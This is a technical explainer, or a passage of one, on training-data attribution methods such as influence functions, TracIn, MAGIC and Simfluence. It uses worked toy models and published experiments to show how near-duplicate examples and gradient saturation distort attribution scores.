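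A leverage correction therefore raises the scores of unique examples far more than those of copies. In the example with nine copies, it raises each copy's score from 0.010 to 0.011 and the unique example's score from 0.25 to 0.5. The corrected scores are exact leave-one-out effects, but the ranking error is worse, because the unique example's score is now 45 times each copy's instead of 25 times.

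### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a correction of this kind that also works for other models. They start from the Newton step, which estimates the effect of removing a group by dividing the summed gradients of the removed examples by the Hessian of the remaining examples. For a squared loss, this gives the retrained parameters exactly. With all five copies removed, the gradients sum to $-5/3$ and the remaining Hessian is 2, which gives the true group effect of 0.833.

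So a Newton step does undo masking, provided that somebody has already identified the group. It also needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, which makes it too expensive for searching through a large number of candidates. Rescaled influence functions avoid this cost by taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding up the results:

$$R(z)=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H_{-z}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad R(S)=\sum_{z\in S}R(z),$$

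where $H_{-z}$ is the Hessian without $z$. For linear and logistic regression, the calculation amounts to dividing the ordinary influence score by $1-h$. In logistic regression, $h$ is the leverage weighted by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

The correction is accurate for single removals. In the classifier version of the five-copy model, where the probability for the right label was 0.686, removing one copy lowers that probability by 0.0239. The influence function predicts 0.0219, and the rescaled version predicts 0.0236. But an equal share of the group effect would be 0.0373, so the corrected score is still far too small to account for the cluster's effect. In the original model with the squared error, the rescaled scores equal the leave-one-out effects, so their sum still understates the group effect.

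Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their method with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, each with 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They removed sets containing 0.1% to 5% of the data, retrained, and compared the actual changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores also ranked the removed sets in the wrong order. The sound recordings were harder, and Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the rescaled estimates were imperfect there too.

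Some of the removed sets were clusters of the examples nearest to a randomly chosen one. The results for these sets suggest that the method can work despite ordinary similarity between examples. But the selection ignored labels, and the experiment removed at most 5% of the data, so many similar examples probably remained in training. The experiment had no planted copies, and the paper makes no claim about near-duplicates.

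Its main theorem excludes the hardest cases. The theorem bounds the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step, assuming that different examples overlap little. In linear regression, this assumption limits their cross-leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect little overlap because gradients of distinct examples tend to be nearly orthogonal when there are many parameters, but the gradients of near-duplicates point in almost the same direction. The theorem covers fewer removals as the overlap grows, and in the five-copy model it covers the removal of at most two copies.

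Rubinstein and Hopkins's later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), adds a second correction, which multiplies the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ of the $n$ training examples are removed. They prove error bounds for logistic regression on independent Gaussian inputs, which almost never include near-duplicates when there are many features. In their experiments with random removals, estimates with both corrections were substantially more accurate than ordinary estimates or those with only the first correction, especially when many examples were removed.

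The new factor depends on what fraction of the dataset is removed, regardless of how similar the removed examples are. For a cluster of ten in a training set of 50,000, the factor is 1.0002, so it cannot make up for masking.

### MAGIC and exact derivatives

For neural networks, the usual influence-function formula introduces further error because it assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it seldom does. Near-duplicates may get low scores partly because the approximation is poor. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) nearly removes this possibility by computing the derivative exactly for real training runs.

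One way to compute influence is to give every training example a weight and treat the whole training run as a function from the weights to the final output. The starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, so the same weights always produce the same model. An algorithm then works backwards through the run. At each step, it computes how the weights of that step's examples affected the next parameters, and through them the final output. Adding up these contributions gives the exact rate at which the output changes with each weight. Training has to be smooth enough for this rate to be informative, which sometimes requires small changes to the training procedure.

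In their main test, Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random subsets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and correlated the predicted test losses with the actual ones. Their method's average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on 50,000 images, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, their method reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing.

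Achieving this accuracy with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for every test example. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it scales poorly to large numbers of test examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed only random subsets and claim nothing about groups of similar examples. Their test could hardly detect masking. If a training set contains ten near-duplicates, removing a random 1% of the data takes out at most one of them more than 99% of the time. A method that scores all ten near zero will predict the results of such removals very well, because the remaining copies preserve the output. Even when a random 20% of the data is removed, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million.

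The five-copy model shows why an exact derivative doesn't help. Its loss is convex and its parameter is at the true minimum, so the influence function already *is* the exact derivative. If $W$ is the total weight on the copies, the prediction is

$$\hat\theta(W)=\frac{W}{W+1},\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dW}=\frac{1}{(W+1)^2}.$$

The slope of this curve falls from 1 at $W=0$ to $1/36$ at $W=5$. After training to convergence, MAGIC would correctly compute $1/36$ for each copy. But using that slope to extrapolate from $W=5$ to $W=0$ underestimates how much the prediction falls. The tangent gives a drop of 0.139, while the actual drop is 0.833. Ilyas and Engstrom find that MAGIC's accuracy drops as they remove more data, and they attribute this to the same kind of curvature.

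MAGIC scores can be larger when training stops early. For instance, after a single gradient step of size 0.05 from $\theta=0$, five copies bring $\theta$ to 0.5. The derivative for each copy is 0.1, and removing one copy lowers $\theta$ by 0.1. Removing all five lowers it exactly five times as much, so there is no masking yet, because each copy has moved the parameter as far as it would have alone. The exact derivative closely matches the leave-one-out effect here, as it does after convergence.

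Some evidence suggests that the same is true in a neural network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that removed single examples from a small network's training set and retrained the network many times. Random variation between individual runs hid the effects almost completely, and the correlation with the predictions was close to zero. The averages over many runs differed slightly, and a method that differentiates through training, like MAGIC, detected the differences. The experiment had no planted duplicates, but it suggests that a good derivative will show a tiny effect as tiny.

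Actually retraining the model instead of using the derivative may not solve the problem either. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) considers a measure that compares models trained on random subsets with and without an example. If the data contain many near-duplicates of that example, the subsets that leave it out will probably include some of them. Models trained on those subsets will then learn much the same thing from the near-duplicates, so the measured effect of the example may shrink.

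## What TracIn and gradient dot products report when copies are present

The scores discussed so far all estimate the effect of removing an example. Pruthi and colleagues argue that this is the worse test of influence when a training set contains copies or near-copies, because deleting one copy probably changes nothing even though the copies together are influential. TracIn instead attributes the change in test loss over training to the examples used at each step. It credits a copy with the fall in loss at the steps that used it, whether or not another copy could have produced the same fall.

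Pruthi and colleagues offer this as a conceptual argument, and their experiments don't test it. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and ranked each image by its TracInCP score on itself. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. But mislabelled images are outliers, with few near-duplicates that share the wrong label, so this result is weak evidence about how TracIn scores copies.

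The TracIn paper gives better support by proving that, when each training step uses one example, scores based on exact loss changes add up to the total fall in test loss. The loss after one step is the loss before the next, so when the changes are summed, all the losses except the first and last cancel. The scores therefore can't leave part of the fall uncredited, as influence functions did.

### The copies share the credit

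To see which examples get the credit, we train the model $y=\theta x$ on $c$ copies of the point $x=1$, $y=1$, this time without the penalty. The optimiser starts at $\theta=0$ and takes small steps. The loss on each copy and the test loss are both $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$.

A step on one copy multiplies the shortfall $1-\theta$ by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If we measure time $t$ as the step size multiplied by the number of passes through the data, the shortfall decays as $e^{-ct}$. The training and test gradients both equal minus the shortfall, so their dot product is $e^{-2ct}$. Over a long run, each copy's TracIn score is therefore

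$$\int_0^\infty e^{-2ct}\,dt=\frac{1}{2c}.$$

TracIn gives each of the five copies a score of 0.1, and the total of 0.5 is the entire fall in the test loss. This total also equals the group effect, because $\theta$ would stay at 0 without the copies. The leave-one-out effect of a copy after such a run is zero, because the other four would still bring $\theta$ to 1. Pruthi and colleagues' claim holds here, and TracIn does split the credit among the copies, although that phrase was a misleading description of influence functions.

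The copies still rank too low. Suppose we add a unique example with its own parameter and use the test loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta_2)^2$, which depends equally on the parameter learned from the cluster and the one learned from the unique example. The unique example scores 0.5, as much as the whole cluster. Each copy scores 0.1 when there are five copies and 0.005 when there are 100. These scores fall more slowly than the influence function's, which fell roughly as $1/c^2$, but anyone who reads only the top of the list will still miss the cluster.

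TracIn scores also don't predict the effect of removing part of a cluster. Three of the five copies have a combined score of 0.3, but repeating the run without them and stopping at time 1 raises the test loss by only 0.009, because the remaining two copies still bring $\theta$ to 0.86. The scores divide up the loss reduction from one particular run. Their sum matches the effect of removing the full cluster because nothing else in this training set teaches the same thing.

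### The copy that comes first gets the most

The equal shares depend on small steps and many passes. Language models often train on most of their text only once, so suppose the optimiser makes a single pass through the five copies with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the shortfall and cuts the test loss to a quarter of its previous value.

| Step | Test loss before | Test loss after | Credit to this copy |
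|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

The first copy gets three quarters of the credit and the fifth gets almost none, although the copies are identical. These shares are based on exact loss changes. With steps this large, the gradient approximation overestimates the first copy's loss change as 0.5. Guu and colleagues object that assigning credit this way hides the equal value of the later copies.

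The first copy's score is large, but its effect on the finished model is no larger than anyone else's. Skipping any one of the five steps leaves $\theta$ at $15/16$ instead of $31/32$. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give a formula that explains why. They estimate the effect of removing an example from step $s$ while keeping the rest of the run the same:

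$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k>s}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the vector of final parameters and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the examples used at step $k$. Each factor in the product shrinks the contribution of $z$ along directions that a later step also trains. In the single pass above, the first copy has a gradient 16 times as large as the fifth's, but four later copies each halve its contribution, and the two factors cancel exactly.

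Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. The estimated effects of training examples on the final model were high for a very brief period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose. Wang and colleagues also note that an example loses the most influence when similar examples follow it. Early copies, which get the most credit from TracIn, may therefore matter least to the finished model.

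Averaging over runs with different data orders evens out the copies' scores. In the five-copy pass, a copy's average score over all positions is 0.0999, almost exactly the equal share. K and Søgaard recommend such averaging because they found that scores depend heavily on the data order. When they changed only the order of the training data, the exact TracIn scores from two runs on handwritten digits had an average correlation of 0.35, and the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 19%. For TracInCP, the figures were 0.85 and 79%. Their data had no planted copies, so redundancy explains at most part of this sensitivity. *SCARV* (2026), a method for redundant text datasets, stabilises the ranking built from the scores without changing the scores themselves.

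### Copies in the same batch

With several examples per step, the exact fall in loss belongs to the batch as a whole, and Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. Shapley values always add up to the total, so this extends the sum property to batches. To a first approximation, each example's share is the same gradient dot product that TracIn uses. A more accurate version includes the curvature of the test loss, $H_f$:

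$$\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z)^\top H_f\sum_{z'\in B}\nabla L(z'),$$

where $B$ is the batch and the optimiser adds up its gradients. The subtracted term grows when other gradients in the batch resemble that of $z$.

Suppose all five copies share one batch at $\theta=0$, with a step size of 0.1. The plain dot product gives each copy a score of 0.1, or 0.5 in total, but the test loss falls by only 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125. The correction lowers each score to 0.075, so the five scores add up to the actual drop. A copy alone in its batch would have a corrected score of 0.095.

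Still, the correction affects only copies that share a batch, and ten near-duplicates scattered through a large dataset seldom do. The correction made little difference when Wang and colleagues ranked about 320,000 training passages for GPT-2, a small language model. When test texts were on a similar topic to a chosen passage, that passage's average rank was 145.6 without the correction and 141.6 with it.

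### What a checkpoint can and cannot see

TracInCP sums over a few saved checkpoints instead of every training step, so the choice of checkpoints matters. In the model with five copies and a unique example, the dot products at time $t$ are $e^{-10t}$ for each copy and $e^{-2t}$ for the unique example.

| Time of checkpoint | One copy | Unique example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.819 | 2.2 |
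| 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.607 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.368 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.135 | 2,981 |

At the start, the examples score alike because the model has learned nothing. The model then learns from the copies five times as fast, so their gradients saturate sooner. By time 1, the five copies together score 0.0002, far below the unique example's 0.135. Someone with only this checkpoint would conclude that the copies contributed practically nothing, although they account for more than half of the fall in the test loss. This saturation also occurs in language models.

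Summing over several checkpoints helps if one of them is early enough. With equal step sizes and checkpoints at times 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the unique example scores 2.1 times as high as a copy. Without the checkpoint at time 0, the ratio is 15. For TracIn over the whole run up to time 1, it is 4.3. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates, and recommend choosing them where it falls steadily. They also warn that scores from the final model alone may be noisy. This advice is sensible in general, but a model may learn a heavily duplicated text before the first checkpoint they would recommend.

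The number of checkpoints used varies widely between papers. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports TracInCP scores for a language model from six checkpoints in each of ten training runs. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses "TracIn" to mean a score from the final checkpoint alone, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also uses only the final checkpoint. The argument that TracIn handles copies well relies on the sum over training, so it doesn't apply to a gradient dot product taken only at the end, even when a paper calls that TracIn.

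The TracInCP formula uses an example only through its gradient at each checkpoint, so exact copies get identical scores regardless of when the optimiser used them. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement in a sense, because the order would be different in another run. They also point out that the formula can score an example that was never in the training set, as if the optimiser had used it at each checkpoint. A sixth copy left out of training would get the same score as the five used in training, so the scores can't help identify which publisher's copy of an article the model learned from.

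### Cosine similarity and crowded lists

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the gradients partly solves the saturation problem. Suppose the test example resembles the copies and has nothing to do with the unique example, so the test loss is again $\tfrac12(1-\theta_1)^2$. Each copy's gradient then points in the same direction as the test gradient, so their cosine is 1 at both time 0 and time 1.

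The dot product is less reliable here. At time 1, the copies' gradients and the test gradient have length $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. A poorly fitted training example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 would have a dot product of 0.00034, about seven times that of a copy. Ranking by cosine instead puts the copies first again.

TracIn and gradient dot products rank all copies of an influential example at the top. If 50 websites carry the same article, a list of the ten most influential examples may show that article ten times, while a different document with a cosine of 0.9 comes 51st. Near-copies have much the same effect, with slightly lower scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) traces this kind of over-counting to scoring examples separately and taking the highest scores, which ignores how the examples interact.

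The cosine can still miss a cluster when the test example also depends on other things. With the original test loss, which depends on both parameters, the test gradient at time 1 consists almost entirely of the part that the unique example affects, because the model has already learned the rest. The cosine is therefore 0.018 for a copy and nearly 1 for the unique example. Rescaling a copy's gradient cannot restore the part of the test gradient that training has removed.

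The next table collects the scores for that test loss, with training stopped at time 1.

| Measure | One copy | All five copies | Unique example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removal | 0.00015 | 0.500 | 0.432 |
| TracIn over the whole run | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.432 |
| Dot product at the start | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Dot product at the end | 0.000045 | 0.0002 | 0.135 |
| Cosine at the end | 0.018 | – | 1.000 |

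TracIn, summed over the whole run, misses the copies in its ranking, but a user who knows which examples belong together can add up their scores and get the correct total. The final dot product misses the copies in both the ranking and the sum. The cosine also misses them here, but it lists too many of them when the test example resembles them and little else.

Over-listing is a practical problem in data selection, where engineers use gradient scores to choose what to train on next. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes how LESS, a widely used method for choosing fine-tuning data, averages gradient cosines over several checkpoints. LESS can therefore select many examples that teach the same thing. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) avoids most of the computation that gradient scores require by predicting them from a numerical summary of each document. The prediction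 is linear in that summary, so near-duplicates with nearly the same summary get nearly the same score.

One remedy is to subtract credit for what the batch already contains. The selection algorithm GREATS, in the form that *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) gives, picks examples one at a time and scores each candidate by

$$\nabla f\cdot\nabla L(z)-\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\sum_{z'\in S}\nabla L(z'),$$

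where $S$ is the set it has already picked. At $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.25, the first copy scores 1, the second 0.75 and the third 0.5. A less relevant example that overlaps with none of them and scores 0.6 would come before the third copy. In this model, the corrected score is exactly the dot product of a copy's current gradient with the test gradient as it would be after a step on the copies already picked. For real networks it is only approximate, because GREATS replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. *OPUS* (2026) uses a similar correction in the pretraining of language models.

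### Simulating the training run

In 2023, Guu and colleagues argued that influence functions spread credit so thinly over redundant examples that all of them can rank low, and that TracIn gives most of the credit to whichever example came first in training. They attributed both problems to the assumption that each example has a fixed effect and that these effects add up. Their method, Simfluence, instead predicts the test loss after every step of a hypothetical training run, so a user can estimate what would have happened without a group of examples or with the examples in a different order.

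The simulator predicts the loss $\ell_t$ after step $t$ from the loss before it:

$$\ell_t=\Big(\sum_{i\in B_t}A_i\Big)\ell_{t-1}+\sum_{i\in B_t}B_i,$$

where $B_t$ is the batch. Each training example has a multiplicative effect $A_i$ and an additive effect $B_i$, which the simulator learns by regression from the recorded losses of earlier runs. Suppose two examples each have $A=0.5$ and $B=0$, and the loss starts at 100. Training on one of them reduces the loss to 50, and training on the other reduces it to 25. The second reduction is half as large, although the examples are equally good, and reversing the order reverses who gets the larger one.

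With $A=0.25$ and $B=0$ for every copy, whatever its position, Simfluence reproduces the single pass through five copies exactly. It also correctly predicts that the final loss is 0.002 instead of 0.0005 without one copy, and stays at 0.5 without any of them. An additive simulator can't match these results, because it predicts the same loss reduction from every copy. Guu and colleagues prove that the exact version of TracIn is an additive simulator, up to a constant factor, when each step uses one example. TracInCP and influence functions are also additive simulators, but they estimate loss changes from hypothetical steps instead of using recorded changes.

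In their main test, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of T0, a three-billion-parameter language model, on two language-understanding tasks, COPA and RTE. Each run used 64 random examples from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulators to 20 runs, used two more to choose settings, and predicted the losses in ten new runs. The rank correlation in the table measures how well a simulator ordered the *test* examples by their final loss.

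| Simulator | COPA: squared error | COPA: rank correlation | RTE: squared error | RTE: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| Additive only (exact TracIn) | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The combined simulator clearly outperformed TracInCP, even though Guu and colleagues rescaled TracInCP's predictions to fit the true losses as closely as possible. Its results were weaker when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. On Winogrande, a third task, its rank correlation was 0.38, and on COPA the multiplicative version did at least as well as the combined one.

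The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from redundancy. None of the datasets had planted near-duplicates, and a multiplicative term will help whenever losses fall quickly at first and slowly later, as most losses do.

Simfluence also has trouble distinguishing redundant examples from complementary ones, because its only information about the model is the current test loss. In the earlier example where the test loss depends on both parameters and starts at 1, training on either a copy or the unique example with a step size of 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.625. Training next on a copy reduces it to 0.531 if the first example was also a copy, but to 0.25 if the first was the unique example. Simfluence must predict the same value in both cases, since the current loss and the next example are the same.

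Guu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the model's parameters, and list other limits. The simulator cannot represent examples that are useful only in combination, such as one that teaches that Paris is in France and another that teaches that France is in Europe. It needs two parameters per training example for every test example. Fitting them takes at least $2n$ recorded training steps for $n$ examples, and the experiments used between $20n$ and $60n$. It also cannot predict the effect of a training example that did not appear in an earlier run.

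### Later simulators

*On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GPTfluence, a simulator that removes the last of these limits. It computes the multiplicative and additive effects from text embeddings, vectors that represent what the training and test examples are about, instead of learning separate numbers for each training example. It can therefore simulate runs with unfamiliar examples, and two near-duplicates with similar embeddings will get similar effects even if only one of them appeared in an earlier run. It can also use the losses from several previous steps instead of just one.

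Chai and colleagues recorded more than 350 training runs of language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When they trained the largest model on instructions from a mixture of tasks, GPTfluence's average rank correlation for final test losses was 0.98, compared with 0.88 for Simfluence and 0.71 for TracInCP. When they fine-tuned on one task at a time, GPTfluence's correlation was 0.933, against 0.931 for Simfluence, but its squared error was about 40% lower.

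A simulator can predict a loss curve well without identifying the examples behind it. Chai and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and used the simulator's scores to look for them. They found about as many with GPTfluence as with random selection, and slightly fewer than with TracInCP, although correcting the examples GPTfluence ranked highest improved the classifier more. They didn't plant near-duplicates either. They name the resources needed to collect so many training runs as a main limitation, which kept them from testing models of 13 billion parameters or more. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, predicting the effect of a different training order without retraining the model.

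## Near-zero scores for examples that look like the test case

People often notice suspicious scores by eye. For example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a red truck, but an attribution method gives a near-zero score to a training photograph of almost the same truck. Such a score can mean that the method has missed an important example, but it can also be correct.

### Three causes

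If the training set contains nine other pictures of the same truck, removing one photograph of it may barely change the model's prediction. The photograph's leave-one-out effect is then small, and a score near zero is accurate.

A training photograph that looks like the test case may score near zero because its gradient is saturated, which shrinks any influence function or gradient dot product computed from the finished model. This can happen even if the photograph has no near-duplicates.

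Or the model may not use the features that the two photographs share. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ for the object and $x_2$ for the background, and the model is $y=\theta x_1$, which uses only the object. The test image is $(1,10)$ and the training image is $(0,10)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, so they look nearly identical, but the training image's gradient is zero because its $x_1$ is zero. Removing it, or a thousand other images with $x_1=0$, would not change $\theta$.

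Masking and saturation often occur together, because a model that trains on ten versions of a photograph usually fits all ten well. They are still separate problems, since a masked example has a small leave-one-out effect, while an example with a saturated gradient may have a large one despite its near-zero score.

### How a perfect fit hides a unique example

The one-parameter model shows how large this error can get. Let the training set contain a single example, $x=1$, $y=1$, and let training minimise $(\theta-1)^2+\lambda\theta^2$. The best parameter is $1/(1+\lambda)$. Without the example, only the penalty remains and $\theta$ drops to 0, so the leave-one-out effect on the prediction is also $1/(1+\lambda)$. The influence function gives

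$$I=(-1)\cdot\frac{1}{2(1+\lambda)}\cdot\frac{-2\lambda}{1+\lambda}=\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Influence score | Actual effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |

As the penalty weakens, the model fits the example more closely and the example matters more, but its score falls towards zero. With no penalty, gradient descent from $\theta=0$ fits the example exactly, so the gradient and the score are both zero even though the entire prediction depends on the example.

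Two examples that score near 0.01 can therefore have very different effects on the prediction when removed. With $\lambda=1$ and nine copies of the point, each copy scores 0.0100 and removing one lowers the prediction by 0.011. With $\lambda=0.01$ and only one copy, that copy scores 0.0098 and removing it lowers the prediction by 0.99.

The exact formula for linear regression gets both cases right. It divides the model's error on the example, $r$, by $1-h$, where $h$ is the leverage. For the single example,

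$$r=-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad 1-h=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \frac{r}{1-h}=-1,$$

whatever the value of $\lambda$. The error shrinks, but the divisor shrinks just as fast. The influence function keeps the numerator and leaves out the divisor, so it goes to zero. Rescaled influence functions restore the divisor and give the exact effect for any positive penalty, but at $\lambda=0$ the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. In a large network, both quantities would be small and hard to estimate accurately.

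Another option is to drop the whole quotient, $r/(1-h)$. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, derive the same expression for image generators, then omit the quotient because it made a negligible difference to their rankings. The remaining expression depends on the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of its loss, and the output gradient does not vanish when the error does.

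Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. It saturates in a particularly simple way. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivatives of these two losses with respect to $p$ are $-\frac1p$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

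The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. At $p=0.5$ the cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient, and at $p=0.999$ it is a thousandth as long. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink toward zero, because its length at the network's raw outputs is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$. An analyst can therefore train a model on cross-entropy as usual and use log-odds only to compute the scores.

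### Telling the causes apart

The most informative test is to retrain without the example, then retrain without its whole cluster. Changing the loss used for the gradients is a check that takes less compute because it needs no retraining.

| Cause of the near-zero score | Retrain without the example | Retrain without its cluster | Recompute the score with log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Little change | Large change | May rise |
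| Saturated gradient of a unique example | Large change | Large change (the example is the whole cluster) | Rises |
| Shared features that the model doesn't use | Little change | Little change | Stays near zero |

An analyst can't separate masking from saturation by changing the loss. In the classifier with five copies, the model gives each copy a probability of 0.686, so the cross-entropy gradient is $-0.314$ and the log-odds gradient is $-1$. A unique example in the same model would also have a log-odds gradient of $-1$. The higher score shows that the example pushes the model in a relevant direction, but not whether other examples push it the same way.

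Each comparison requires several retraining runs, and the analyst has to find the cluster of near-duplicates first. If the training set contains ten pictures of the truck and the analyst removes only eight, the other two may preserve the prediction and make the eight look irrelevant.

### Dividing out the length of the gradient

Before the language-model experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) had already described saturation in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, where they call it the low-loss penalty. Gradient-based methods rank an example as uninfluential because the model predicts it confidently. They warn that this can make whole groups of highly influential examples disappear from the rankings.

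Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a two-class classifier on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros. One class contained frogs, and the other contained airplanes and the zeros. When the classifier labels a new handwritten zero, the training zeros are the obvious explanation, since nothing else in the training set looks like it. Yet the standard estimators, including influence functions and TracInCP, consistently failed to rank the zeros near the top. Hammoudeh and Lowd then rescaled every gradient to length 1. This improved every estimator, in the best case raising the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, by a factor of 25. For TracInCP, the change amounts to summing the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients over the checkpoints.

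The zeros also resemble one another, so removing a single one would probably change little. The normalised scores no longer estimate the effect of removing one example, so they still rank the zeros highly. This suited the work's purpose, which was to find examples that an attacker had planted in a training set, and the normalised method often found all of them.

However, normalising discards the gradient's length, so an example that barely moved the model gets the same score as one that moved it a long way in the same direction. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that gradient length has a significant effect on training, but say the usual approximations overemphasise it.

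### A benchmark of invented facts

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, Yu and colleagues' collection of invented facts and paraphrased documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on these documents. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have learned them in earlier training.

In the first task, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. The names of the functions and values are new tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Another language model wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and span seven genres, such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test questions have the form "The output of f2(67) is", and the training documents never use that phrasing. The main experiments use 50 facts, with 1,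 5, 10, 30 or 50 documents for each.

Every method scores all the documents for each question. Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked ones. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
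| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn, eight checkpoints | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact grows, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Masking would lower recall in this way, but so does compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers, which accounts for much of TRAK's decline. With 126,976 numbers, TRAK's recall with 50 documents per fact is 0.51 instead of 0.07. The gradient dot product's recall does not decline. It is slightly below chance when each fact has one document and slightly above chance when there are more.

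The clearest sign of saturation is that the final dot product gives a low rank to a document even when no other document mentions the function or its value. Masking is impossible in this case, because the model could not have learned the answer without that document. The model had also trained on each document 200 times and predicted its text with great confidence.

### Which tokens carry the evidence

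Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call dilution. A document's score is an average over its tokens, and only a few of these express the fact, so noise from the rest obscures their contribution. The researchers tried computing the gradients from log-odds instead of cross-entropy, and also tried averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document.

The two explanations are connected. The token that gives the function's value matters most, but a well-trained model predicts it with near certainty, so the factor $1-p$ shrinks its gradient to almost zero. Less predictable words that have nothing to do with the question keep their gradients. The value tokens appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens at 0.2 to 1.3 times the rate expected by chance under cross-entropy, and at 5 to 11 times that rate under log-odds.

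The next table gives recall averaged over the different numbers of documents, including results for two harder versions of the test. In one, Yu and colleagues added a distractor for each document, a single line that copies the question's format and ends in the same value but names a different function. The other is a separate task in which documents state invented rules for sending objects to one of two queues.

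| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
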